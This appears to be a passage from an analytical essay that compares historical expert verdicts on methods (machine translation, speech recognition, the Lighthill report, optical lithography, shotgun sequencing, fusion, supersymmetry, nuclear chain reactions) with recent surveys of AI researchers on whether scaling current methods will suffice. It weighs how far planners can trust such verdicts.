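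The public heard a simpler message than the committee had given. In *ALPAC*, a short history, Hutchins (1996) writes that the message reaching other scientists was one of hopelessness, and that substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years. The committee had recommended continued support for computational linguistics, and Pierce later specified $2.5 to $3 million a year because colleagues feared that officials would cut everything.

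Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried translating with statistics instead of hand-written rules. They had a computer estimate from the bilingual records of Canada's parliament how likely each English phrase was to correspond to each French one. Google offered free statistical translation from 2006 and began switching to neural networks in 2016. Rule-based programs had found users in the meantime, mostly people who wanted a rough version quickly, but they never translated arbitrary text accurately. ALPAC's judgement of the methods of its day therefore held up very well, though some people wrongly took it as a judgement on the goal of machine translation itself.

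Pierce went further in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter he published in an American acoustics journal in 1969. According to 古井 (2015), a Japanese retrospective with the same title, Pierce argued that people make out very little of what others say from the sound alone and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. This is why a native speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. General speech recognition would therefore need a machine with roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce called the existing research a deception and a waste of money.

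This was one man's opinion, but he was powerful, and Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for some years. He had also chaired ALPAC, so the two verdicts shouldn't count as separate evidence of what experts thought.

Pierce was right about the recognizers of 1969, which could handle only small vocabularies and few speakers, and right that sound alone isn't enough. But engineers found a simple substitute for the native speaker's expectations by calculating from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. By 1997, people could buy dictation software that handled continuous speech and a large vocabulary on an ordinary personal computer. The software didn't understand the words and made many mistakes, but it did the job Pierce had thought would need human-like intelligence.

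### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion on AI to help it handle a growing number of grant applications. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and consulting researchers and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

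Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities a program must consider grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that examines every line four moves deep, counting both sides' moves, must therefore examine 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines. At eight moves deep, the number is about 2.3 trillion. A computer 1,000 times faster could search not quite two moves deeper in the same time. Lighthill thought the only programs that escaped this explosion were those that people had given a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem.

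From this he concluded that machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech was "wholly wasted". He reported that people who studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, before the end of the 20th century. He refused to speculate about anything later.

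It is unclear whether AI researchers agreed with Lighthill. He wrote that most of them confessed to disappointment with the previous 25 years, and he listed about 50 people whose work or comments he had used, but he didn't count opinions. Researchers could also be disappointed without thinking their methods hopeless, and Lighthill mentioned that some had recovered their optimism after seeing Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss a table-top world of toy blocks in English. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that the survey referred to many researchers but to no specific papers. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland accepted much of the survey but defended basic research on intelligent mechanisms, the part Lighthill most wanted to discourage, and doubted that the practical work could flourish without it. Officials listened to Lighthill anyway, and the British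 academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Lighthill's broad forecast was right, because nobody had built a general learning system of that kind by 2000. The researchers who had written to him about machines exceeding human intelligence by then were badly wrong. His narrower forecasts were less accurate. US banks were using neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques by the late 1990s, about 25 years after he had judged handwriting recognition to be out of reach. The combinatorial explosion is still a real obstacle to exhaustive search, but a program doesn't have to search exhaustively. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, so it could ignore nearly all possible lines. In 1972, Lighthill had accurately noted that chess programs depended on human judgement to evaluate positions and that nobody thought learning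 programs could yet be applied to the game.

### Neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s

Back-propagation made neural networks popular again, but within a decade many machine-learning researchers had moved on to methods such as support vector machines, which were based on neater mathematics and often did as well or better on the small datasets of the time. They judged that networks with many layers were too hard to train to be worth the trouble.

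There was a sound reason for this judgement. Back-propagation sends the error signal backwards through every layer, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its units' response. The most common units had a slope of at most 0.25. With connection weights near 1, a signal that crosses eight such layers shrinks by a factor of at least 4⁸, or about 65,000, so the early layers hardly learn.

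In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with eight trained layers in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the best rival entry. Back-propagation and the network's basic layout dated from the 1980s. The newer ingredients were units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, a technique to stop the network memorizing its training examples, graphics processors to do the arithmetic, and 1.2 million labelled photographs. Sceptics of neural networks had been right about the networks available to them, and the improvement came mostly from scale, together with a few modest ideas.

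No poll from the 1990s or early 2000s shows how many researchers had dismissed neural networks. The closest measurement is a survey run between November 2012 and mid-2013, just after the ImageNet competition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people, from philosophers of AI to the field's most cited researchers, which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. They could choose as many as they liked. Of the 170 who answered, 39.6% chose neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. These were the main contributors to the ImageNet result, yet most respondents left each of them out. More people (47.9%) chose cognitive science. The answers suggest that the field was divided over neural networks more than hostile to them, though support may have been lower a year earlier.

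### Methods that experts expected to be enough

Experts have also been too optimistic about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, gave a talk in 1957 that he and Allen Newell published the next year. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would compose music that critics found beautiful. They also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years late. It did so by examining about 200 million positions a second, on hardware that didn't exist in the 1950s.

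The next wave of confidence was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. The first commercially successful one checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and other governments hurried to respond. Britain, which had turned away from AI after Lighthill, started a large programme.

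The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it had aimed for. Expert systems were useful for narrow tasks, but people had to write every rule, and large sets of rules were hard to keep consistent. Muehlhauser's impression is that most of the excitement was about profitable narrow programs, and relatively little was about human-level AI. If so, the enthusiasts were right for a while about what expert systems could do, although the larger hope of human-level AI failed.

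Many early researchers were less confident than Simon. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost every survey since.

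About three-fifths of those answers gave dates that had passed by 2022, so the group was too optimistic on balance, though far less so than its famous contemporaries. Respondents gave no probabilities, and as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, it isn't clear that Michie ran the poll. But it is the only measurement of opinion from the period, and its results differ a lot from the quotations people usually repeat, some of which are unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

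### Why verdicts on a whole family tend to fail

The sceptical verdicts look quite different depending on which claim one marks.

| Verdict | The method as it stood | The wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Right | ALPAC left it open; those who heard "hopeless" were wrong by about 2006 |
| Perceptrons, 1969 | Right, by proof | Wrong by 1986 |
| Speech recognition, 1969 | Right | Wrong by 1997 |
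| General AI, 1972 | Right | Right until 2000, where Lighthill stopped; wrong on handwriting |
| Neural networks, 1990s and 2000s | Mostly right | Wrong by 2012 |

These cases are famous partly because of the reversals, so they can't show how often such verdicts fail in general. They do suggest why some parts of a verdict fail more often than others. Experts who say that a program translates badly can point to its translations, but when they say that nothing of the kind will ever work, they are predicting what other people will invent, and knowing the current method helps much less with that.

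One objection is that "family" is loosely defined. Someone who wants to make the sceptics look wrong can count the perceptron and the 2012 network as the same idea, while a sceptic can call every improvement a new method. The objection has some force. In translation, the rule-based family never reached the goal, and a different family succeeded. In neural networks, the successful method was recognizably a descendant of the rejected one. In both cases, a planner who treated a verdict on one method as a verdict on the goal would have been surprised.

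How much weight the AAAI result deserves depends on what "scaling up current AI approaches" means. It sounds like a larger version of a method as it stood in early 2025, and verdicts of that type have a good record in these cases. If "current approaches" means larger pre-training runs, the sceptical majority deserves considerable trust. But the term could also include newer methods, such as step-by-step reasoning and agents, that were still changing quickly when the respondents answered. The more the term covers, the closer their verdict is to one on a whole family of methods, and the less weight it should carry.

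Experts' accounts of what was missing should also be treated with care. Yngve thought that translation had hit a "semantic barrier" and needed machines that understood the text. Michie, an enthusiast, was sure that only "knowledge-based systems" could solve the problem. In Winograd's example, if city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", it means the women. A reader needs to know something about politics to tell which is meant. These researchers were right that machines would need such knowledge, but mostly wrong to expect that people would build it in. Language models picked up enough from ordinary text to handle such sentences. Many AAAI respondents similarly thought that human-level reasoning would need a large share of symbolic techniques. They could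 be right that current systems reason poorly in some respects but wrong that symbolic techniques are the remedy.

The cases also give limited support for expecting a long wait. It took 17 years to get from *Perceptrons* to trained hidden layers, 28 from Pierce's letter to usable dictation, and about 40 from ALPAC to free translation on the web. If missing ideas took that long to find today, planners would have decades if a stall claim were correct. But the fields were tiny by present standards, computers were slow, and funders had withdrawn money partly because of the verdicts, so the delays are weak evidence about how quickly a large, well-funded field would find a missing idea now.

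### The 2022 survey of language researchers

For most of these verdicts, the only evidence that experts agreed is people's memories or what funders did. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) provides much better evidence. It reports a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two months after the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall and about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The analysis covers 327 researchers who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia, and Americans and Twitter users were probably over-represented.

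Only 17% of respondents who took a side agreed that scaling up "established existing techniques", with whatever computing power and data might become available by 2100, would be enough to deal with any important practical problem in NLP. The rest disagreed, which is close to claiming that current methods will stall.

Michael and colleagues also had respondents predict how many of their peers would agree. The average guess, 47%, was too high, and was the largest error on any question in the survey. Respondents underestimated support for rival ideas. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammatical or semantic graphs, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions that experts design into a system.

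Active researchers overestimated support for scaling in their own field at the time by 30 percentage points, probably because prominent advocates made the view seem more common than it was. This is a reason to be less confident in claims about what "everyone" in AI believed in 1969 or 2005, and to prefer the AAAI survey, despite its faults, to impressions from conferences and social media.

The 30-point error is the only part of the scaling question that can be checked so far. The statement concerns what will happen by the end of the century, and it says "any important" problem, so a single exception would make it false. A respondent might have expected language models to become extraordinarily good and still have disagreed because some language with a few thousand speakers will never have enough written text. The 83% who disagreed therefore weren't necessarily predicting that progress would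 stop. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI.

It is also unclear which techniques counted as established in mid-2022. Researchers had been training language models with human feedback for a few years, but work on having models write out intermediate steps was only months old. Anyone who credits later progress to existing techniques has to count both as established, which a sceptic could dispute.

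The claims about linguistic structure are easier to assess provisionally. Since 2022, developers have produced language models that translate, summarize, answer questions and write programs far better than before, without building in grammatical or semantic graphs. That counts against the half who thought such structure necessary, but it doesn't refute them, because they said only that some important problems would need it and set no date.

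On a question that did specify a date, 61% of respondents thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, since even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet that description. On another, 30% expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Spending has risen steeply so far, but a higher peak also makes a fall of that size easier to imagine, and more than five years remain in the forecast period.

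## Past expert judgements about methods in other fields

In the AI cases, sceptics were usually right about the method they were judging but often wrong about what would develop from it. That pattern could be peculiar to a young field. In older technologies, experts have sometimes correctly dismissed a method and sometimes trusted one that then disappointed them. A few cases of each kind can't show how often experts are right, but they can show what sort of reasoning led to the good judgements.

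### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer lines make faster chips. From 1977, engineers confidently predicted that light would soon reach the limit of how fine a line it could print, and that X-rays or electron beams, with their much shorter wavelengths, would replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced these predictions using the trade press and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry.

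The engineers started from a standard formula of optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and the factory's process. In the late 1970s k was about 1 and NA about 0.167, so light with a wavelength of 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) gave features of 2.6 microns. Engineers doubted that they could use wavelengths much below 0.24 microns, which put the limit on feature size at 1.44 microns.

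A bigger lens would have printed smaller features, but it makes focusing harder. The depth over which the image stays sharp is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², where NA is the lens's numerical aperture, so it shrinks faster than the features do as NA increases. Chipmakers wanted that depth to be at least three times the smallest feature. With k = 1, the smallest feature is wavelength / NA, so this requires 0.5 / NA² ≥ 3 / NA, or NA ≤ 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, which made the cap on lens size seem like a physical law.

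The 3 in that inequality was only what factories of the time were used to. As they learned to work with less margin, the ratio fell to about 1, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and built lenses that Western engineers, who thought of optics as a finished science, had not considered possible. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k. The formula stayed the same throughout:

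| | Wavelength (microns) | NA | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| With larger lenses | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| With better resists as well | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Machines of the 2010s | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. Resor, writing in a trade magazine, recalls a later roadmap in which optical lithography ended after 0.13 microns, and says that roadmap "didn't last long". Chipmakers got below the 0.04 microns in the table by printing one layer in several exposures. They didn't begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light (wavelength 0.0135 microns) until around 2019, four decades after the first predictions.

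Nobody polled the engineers, so the best evidence that many of them believed in the limit is their employers' spending on alternatives. IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, which, according to the industry site SemiWiki, rested on the assumption that optical lithography could not go below 0.25 microns. The alternatives did have finer resolution. Pease notes that researchers had made a 10-nanometre feature with an electron beam by the early 1960s. But the feature size that X-ray lithography had to reach kept shrinking, from the 1 to 1.5 microns that designers of the first X-ray aligners aimed for to about 0.1 microns by 1994.

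The engineers were right about the formula, and right that much shorter wavelengths would eventually prevail. Henderson argues that they erred because, after years of small improvements, people in the industry took the current performance of lenses, resists and factories so much for granted that they mistook it for an absolute limit.

### Whole-genome shotgun sequencing

In 1997 sequencing machines read only about 500 letters of DNA at a time, and the human genome has about three billion. The groups in the public Human Genome Project all worked clone by clone. They cut the genome into pieces of 40,000 to 400,000 letters, copied each piece in bacteria, worked out where on the chromosomes it belonged, and then broke it into readable fragments. Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed breaking up the whole genome at once, without first mapping the pieces.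 They would read millions of random fragments and use a computer to fit them together by their overlaps.

Random sampling would miss little of the genome. Reads that cover it c times over on average miss a fraction of about e^(−c), which is under 1% when c is 5. The serious worry was that about half the human genome consists of sequences that occur in many similar copies, and a computer can easily join a fragment to the wrong copy. The proposed remedy was to read both ends of longer fragments of known length, so that a pair of reads could span a repeated sequence.

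Green (1997), in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, replied that a new approach should be as likely to succeed as the existing one and offer a significant advantage, such as lower cost, and that this one met neither condition. This is a milder claim than "it can't work", and it came from only one scientist. All the groups used clones, but that shows what they had committed to, not necessarily what they believed.

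Celera Genomics, which had hired Myers, used the shotgun method to sequence the fruit-fly genome, which it published in 2000. At the end of 2002, Powledge called the method conventional in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age*. The public mouse project had used it to produce a better draft than the first human one, and the fly sequence was approaching the official standard for finished work, which is less than one error in 10,000 letters.

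The outcome for the human genome is still arguable. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that Celera's 300 machines generated 14.8 billion letters in nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times, and that the company combined them with data from the public project. In 2002, leaders of that project argued that Celera had therefore not tested its method. They said Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial reads that overlapped so evenly that a computer could simply rebuild the public version. Celera's scientists denied this, and in 2004 they published an assembly made from the company's own reads. It covered most of the genome well but lost much of the recently duplicated DNA, as the sceptics had feared.

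The shotgun method was good enough to produce a useful draft of the human genome, but could not produce a complete one with the machines of the time. Anyone planning around the arrival of human genome data needed to know about the draft. The public project brought its own draft forward to keep up with Celera, so the disputed method made data available earlier, long before the experts had settled whether it worked.

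### Propellers near the speed of sound

A propeller tip moves forward with the aircraft while it spins, so its speed through the air is √(V² + u²), where V is the aircraft's speed and u is the tip's rotational speed. If an aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, at a height where sound travels at about 300, and its propeller tips rotate at 250, the tips move through the air at 320 metres a second. They are then moving faster than sound, while the aircraft is at two-thirds the speed of sound. Designers can normally treat air as incompressible, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* explains that doing so causes larger errors as speed rises. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form, drag climbs steeply and the blades lose efficiency. Spinning the blades more slowly helps only until the aircraft's forward speed is enough to bring the tips close to the speed of sound.

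*Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, an early paper from the US government's aeronautics committee, describes a "tradition general among aeronautical engineers" that propeller tips face a physical speed limit at about the speed of sound. The engineers reasoned by analogy with cavitation, which reduces the thrust of a ship's propeller. The paper disputes the tradition, and a dissenter's complaint is decent evidence of what most colleagues thought. The paper was right on the narrow point that propeller tips can move faster than sound, though this makes noise and wastes power.

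The stronger argument, about the whole aircraft, was what the historian Edward Constant called a "presumptive anomaly" in a 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet. In such a case, the existing technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under some future conditions or that something quite different would do much better. Only a minority correctly judged that progress with propellers would stall. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany were among the few who acted on such reasoning, while most of the industry went on improving propellers and piston engines, which were still setting records.

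The same physics had earlier supported the opposite advice. In the early 1920s, Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, calculated for the US Army's air service that at 250 miles an hour a simple jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful work, though the gap narrowed as speed increased. He ruled out jets only for the speeds then expected. He was right, and readers could tell from his report that the conclusion might no longer hold if aircraft became much faster.

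Engineers also measured the losses directly. A later report by Stack, Draley and colleagues for the government's aeronautics committee describes wind-tunnel tests of two propeller designs at up to 0.725 times the speed of sound. In 1939 a German piston-engined aircraft set a record of 755 kilometres an hour. Fifty years later the record for such aircraft was 850, only 13% higher, and no aircraft driven by propellers alone has passed the speed of sound in level flight. The first jet flew in 1939, about ten years after Whittle had the idea. The claim that propellers would reach a limit was correct, but the limit delayed faster aircraft very little, because engineers could use the theory that predicted it to decide where to look for a replacement.

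### Controlled fusion

Experts can also be too sure that a method will be enough. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and hydrogen bombs have used it since 1952. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a UN conference on atomic energy, predicted useful electricity from fusion by 1975. According to Time's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha replied that it was conservative. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 forecast by David Rose, who expected full-scale development to begin within five years and power to reach the grid 20 to 30 years later. The US energy research agency ERDA's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) set out a $15 billion plan for a demonstration reactor between 1993 and 2005. Fusion power is still confined to experiments, according to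 Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*

The views of prominent individuals and an official plan don't show what most researchers thought. The field wasn't uniformly hopeful either. Researchers' published estimates of the wait for a first power plant grew from about 19 years in the early 1990s to about 28 a decade later, then fell to about 18 by 2023.

The optimists were right that nothing in physics forbids a fusion power plant, but they were wrong to treat the lack of a known barrier as a sign that the work would go quickly. Bhabha pointed out that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old. But a fission reactor needs enough uranium in the right arrangement, while a fusion reactor has to hold gas at around 100 million degrees. In 1955, physicists knew very little about how gas behaves at that temperature.

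ERDA's dates depended on funding that Congress never provided on the scale planned, so the forecast has had no fair test. Optimists about fusion could also point to a steep trend. The usual measure of performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement time of the gas, rose roughly 10,000-fold from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. It then hardly moved for two decades, largely because the next step needed a machine costing tens of billions of dollars. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating AI trends, although AI companies have so far found the money.

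### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Supersymmetry is the theory that every known type of elementary particle has a partner, so far unseen. Much of its appeal came from a puzzle about the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the origin of mass. In the standard theory, quantum effects should make this mass enormous unless very large numbers happen to cancel. Physicists call a theory that avoids such coincidences "natural". Partner particles would make these numbers cancel automatically if they weren't much heavier than about a thousand protons, a range the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could reach.

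Physicists left unusually good records of whether they expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find supersymmetry. *More LHC Predictions*, a blog post that collects forecasts from before the machine started, reports that Chris Llewellyn Smith, a former head of the laboratory that runs it, gave supersymmetry a 60% chance. *What will the LHC discover* (2008), by a sceptical physicist, gave it 0.1%, against 80% for the Higgs. Physicists in Copenhagen had been betting cognac on the question since 2000. When the deadline passed without a result, partly because construction ran late, they extended it to June 2016 and let everyone switch sides. NBIA (2016), from the institute that hosted the bet, says few did. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) counts 20 signatures for supersymmetry and 24 against on the extension. The Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, who bet against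 it, says in Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* that the theory would explain things but would itself need an explanation.

The closest thing to a poll is in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018). In August 2011 they wrote to about 15,000 particle physicists, and 1,435 replied. When asked what would best explain any new physics the LHC found, 23% of theorists and 24% of experimentalists chose supersymmetry. It was the most popular named theory, but 28% chose "something totally unexpected". These numbers give little support to the familiar story that most physicists expected supersymmetry. About 35% also gave the Higgs a chance of 40% or less, and the LHC found it within a year.

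The partner particles haven't been found. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) reports no significant excess of events. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2026), which uses another of the collider's detectors, also reports none. The LHC shut down in June for an upgrade, with a restart planned for 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). Supersymmetry could still be found, but the bettors' deadlines have passed, and the versions that made it seem so likely now look doubtful.

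The calculations were fine, but a premise failed. Mättig and Stöltzner also asked what had guided people's choice of theory. Depending on the group and the criterion, between 16% and 22% put naturalness, elegance or simplicity first, while fewer than 10% put a better fit to data first. *The State of Supersymmetry after Run I of the LHC* (2013), a review by a supporter, concedes that parsimony and naturalness were "perhaps not the right foundations". A prediction derived rigorously from a preference about how nature ought to be is no more reliable than that preference.

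### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1939

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds. The year before, two physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, some 70 times the energy of the proton that caused it. But only roughly one proton in a billion caused a split, so the experiment returned less than a ten-millionth of the energy that went into the beam. Albert Einstein was similarly dismissive a year later, comparing the process to shooting at birds in the dark where there are few birds. Nobody polled physicists on the question, but it's hard to think of two with more authority at the time.

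Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the speech in a newspaper and looked for a way around Rutherford's argument. Rutherford's calculation depended on every reaction needing its own accelerated particle. Neutrons, discovered in 1932, carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and the split released more neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself. If each split causes k more on average, a single split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, about 10²⁴ nuclei split in the 80th generation alone, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

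Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject in case Germany built a bomb. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to talk to Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading experts on neutrons.

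As Szilard later told it, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He explained that there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Nobody in the room disputed the 10% estimate, which was quite reasonable on the evidence available, but they disagreed about how to act on it. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. A researcher who answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey with 10% in mind was in Fermi's position, but whoever has to write the safety plan is in Rabi's and must consider how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

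Szilard also ran a cheap experiment. In March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons using radium rented with a borrowed $2,000. A group in Paris detected them too and published the result, although Szilard had asked them not to. Keeping the result secret required everyone's agreement, which he didn't have. In December 1942, Fermi himself directed the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

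The story depends on what Szilard remembered decades later, and people retell it because the outcome Fermi gave a 10% chance happened. Rabi's point would have been just as sound if it hadn't.

### Derived and extrapolated limits

Good and bad verdicts both came with respectable calculations, but they differed in whether anyone could change the inputs. The case against fast propellers relied on the speed of sound and the behaviour of air near that speed, which no designer could change. The case against optical lithography used a true formula with the values 3 and 0.167, which engineers at several companies were working to change. Rutherford's energy balance was correct for particle beams, but he applied it to atomic energy in general.

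A derived limit follows from established theory and applies to every possible version of the method, whereas an extrapolated limit assumes that some feature of the present version will last. Planners who can't judge the physics can still ask a sceptic to list the assumptions, then find out whether anyone is being paid to make one of them false.

A few claims about AI have been proved mathematically, including the one about single-layer perceptrons. More recently, complexity theorists proved a limit on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain step-by-step problems of arbitrary length in a single pass, however it is trained. The limit no longer applies if the transformer can write out intermediate steps before answering, as models now routinely do. The theorem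 therefore covers only part of what "current methods" includes.

Other arguments look like derivations but depend on assumptions that may not hold. LeCun has argued that if a language model has a chance e of going wrong at each word, its chance of getting through n words without error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would be error-free about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. An agent that runs its own program, sees it fail and repairs it violates the second assumption. The argument that progress will stall because the stock of human text is finite also depends on an assumption, that models will keep needing as much of it. Developers are working hard on artificial data, reinforcement learning and getting more out of each document, and any of these could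 change how much human text a model needs.

The claims about missing abilities, such as continual learning and causal reasoning, are extrapolated from what current systems do badly. They may still be true, and some extrapolated limits hold for decades. But nobody has derived a limit that covers all the methods in use when the AAAI members answered, so the judgement of the 76% looks much more like the lithography engineers' forecasts than the case against the propeller.

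The insiders' case has the same weakness. The scaling law is a curve fitted to past results, and fusion research had an impressive curve too. No theory shows that lower prediction error leads to general intelligence. That step is an assumption, much as naturalness was for supersymmetry. Planners are therefore choosing between two extrapolations and shouldn't treat either as a law. If a sceptic derived a limit from theory that covered reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and agents, it should change a safety plan more than another thousand survey responses would.

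## How often such judgements were right

One could judge how far to trust the 76% by calculating how often similar past verdicts were right, but the result depends mostly on how broadly one defines "method".

Each verdict in the table below has two scores. On the narrow reading, a verdict that a method wouldn't be enough is right if nobody reached the goal with the method as it stood, at any scale. On the broad reading, it is right only if nobody reached the goal with any later method based on the same idea either. For verdicts that a method would be enough, the tests are reversed. "Partly right" covers goals that people reached only in part or long after the promised date, and old methods that needed only modest additions. The last column gives the number of years from the verdict to the event that settled it.

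| Verdict | Judged | This exact method | This family of methods | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation by rules, 1966 | Not enough | Right | Right | 40, by another method |
| Perceptrons, 1969 | Not enough | Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Speech recognition, 1969 | Not enough | Right | Wrong | 28 |
| AI programs, 1972 | Not enough | Right | Partly right | About 25 |
| Neural networks, 1990s and 2000s | Not enough | Partly right | Wrong | 5 to 20 |
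| Optical lithography, about 1978 | Not enough | Right | Wrong | Under 16 |
| Shotgun sequencing, 1997 | Not enough | Partly right | Wrong | 5 |
| Propellers near the speed of sound, 1920s and 1930s | Not enough | Right | Right | Still holds |
| Energy from atoms, 1933 | Not enough | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Chess programs, 1957 | Enough | Wrong | Partly right | 40 |
| Expert systems, 1981 | Enough | Partly right | Partly right | About 10 |
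| Fusion power, 1955 | Enough | Wrong | Undecided | 71 so far |

Supersymmetry is left out because the physicists who bet on it were almost evenly split. The 1920s calculation about jets is also left out, because it compared fuel use only at the speeds expected at the time.

If "partly right" counts as half, the nine sceptical verdicts score 8 out of 9 (89%) on the narrow reading and 2.5 out of 9 (28%) on the broad one. The broad score also depends on how the family of methods is defined. If the family includes all translation by computer, not just translation by hand-written rules, the 1966 verdict becomes wrong and the score falls to 17%. If the new units and graphics processors of 2012 created a different family of neural network, the score rises from 28% to 39%. The optimists did no better, since none of their three verdicts was fully right.

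The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because some of these experts did little more than report that existing machines didn't work.

### Why the table can't give a base rate

A base rate is how often judgements of a given kind turn out right, and estimating it requires a representative sample. Remembered cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember experts who were wrong about something that changed the world than experts who rightly doubted something that never happened. In 1967, for example, two famous futurists listed human hibernation for months at a time among the innovations they thought very likely by 2000, and hardly anyone remembers those who doubted it.

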